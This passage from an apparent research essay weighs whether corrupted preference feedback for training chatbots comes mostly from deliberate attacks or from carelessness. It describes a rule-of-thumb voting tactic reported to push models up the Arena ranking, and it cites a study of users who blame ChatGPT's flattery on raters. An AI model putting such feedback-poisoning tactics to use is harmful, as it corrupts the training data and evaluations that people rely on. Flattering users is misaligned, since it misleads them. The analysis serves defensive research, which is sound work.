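The adversarial account is useful only when the corrupted share of feedback, ε, is small, and there is better evidence that it is small for deliberate attacks than for other errors. In the simulations, a few hundred or a few thousand rigged votes are between 0.03% and 2% of the totals. Random clicking by spammers could raise the share to 8% or 10%, and counting the disputed feedback on BlenderBot would raise it to 30%. A single ε that covered both attacks and other errors would have to be larger than the theory allows with a realistic number of features.

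Defenders of the adversarial account can answer that its guarantees don't depend on how often attacks occur, and that precautions can be justified before anyone has attacked. The lack of recorded attacks on preference data is also weak evidence of safety, since a flipped label looks exactly like an honest one and companies have little reason to publish their failures.

This is a good argument for having a defence, but it doesn't help the developer choose ε. Protecting against a larger share of corrupted feedback reduces accuracy on clean data, as trimming and the DPO penalty both showed, so the developer has to weigh that loss against an estimate of how much corruption to expect. The best sources for that estimate are logs, spam audits and repeated questions, which mostly reveal carelessness.

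### Whether labelers know enough to lie profitably

A labeler who wants to gain by lying needs some idea of how the developer will use her answers, and hired labelers probably know very little about this. An and Du note that training can follow a voting rule that its designers never meant to choose. In that case, labelers are unlikely to know which rule it is.

Some ordinary users understand that human feedback can make a chatbot more flattering. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) quotes people who blame ChatGPT's flattery on human raters who reward agreement, and some who think that all users shape the model through their interactions with it. Their comments don't suggest that they know how the developer weights or combines the feedback.

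Arena's voters know much more, because they can look up the scoring method and the current scores, and the site names both models after each vote. They don't need precise calculations to manipulate the ranking. Fleisig and colleagues compared a voter who calculates the best lie for every comparison with one who uses a rule of thumb, voting for her favourite when it appears and otherwise for the weaker model. The calculated votes raised models by up to 20 places, and the rule of thumb raised them by up to 15. The rule of thumb worked better near the top of the ranking, where it brought 15 models into the top five, compared with eight for the calculated votes.

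A labeler can also exaggerate without knowing the rule, by always choosing the kind of answer she prefers. She needs detailed knowledge only for lies like the one in the Borda count example, where she votes against her own preference.

Defenders of the strategic account can also argue that labelers haven't lied much because they have had little to gain, and that this could change once they know what is at stake. Betting markets offer some support for this. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026) studied bets on cryptocurrency prices on Polymarket, where traders could change a bet's outcome by trading the currency itself. In the 79 days before Polymarket changed its rule, 921 accounts made $7.4 million on manipulated bets, or about $8,000 each. Polymarket then began settling bets on an average price, which is harder to move. Over the next 79 days, the same accounts made $8,000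 in total.

Polymarket changed the rule so that manipulation was no longer profitable, and it didn't have to identify the manipulators or prove their intent. Kleine Buening and colleagues propose the same remedy for labelers. The drop may overstate the rule's effect, though. The researchers identified manipulators by their profits on the manipulated bets, so the group probably included some traders who had only been lucky, and whose profits would have fallen under any rule.
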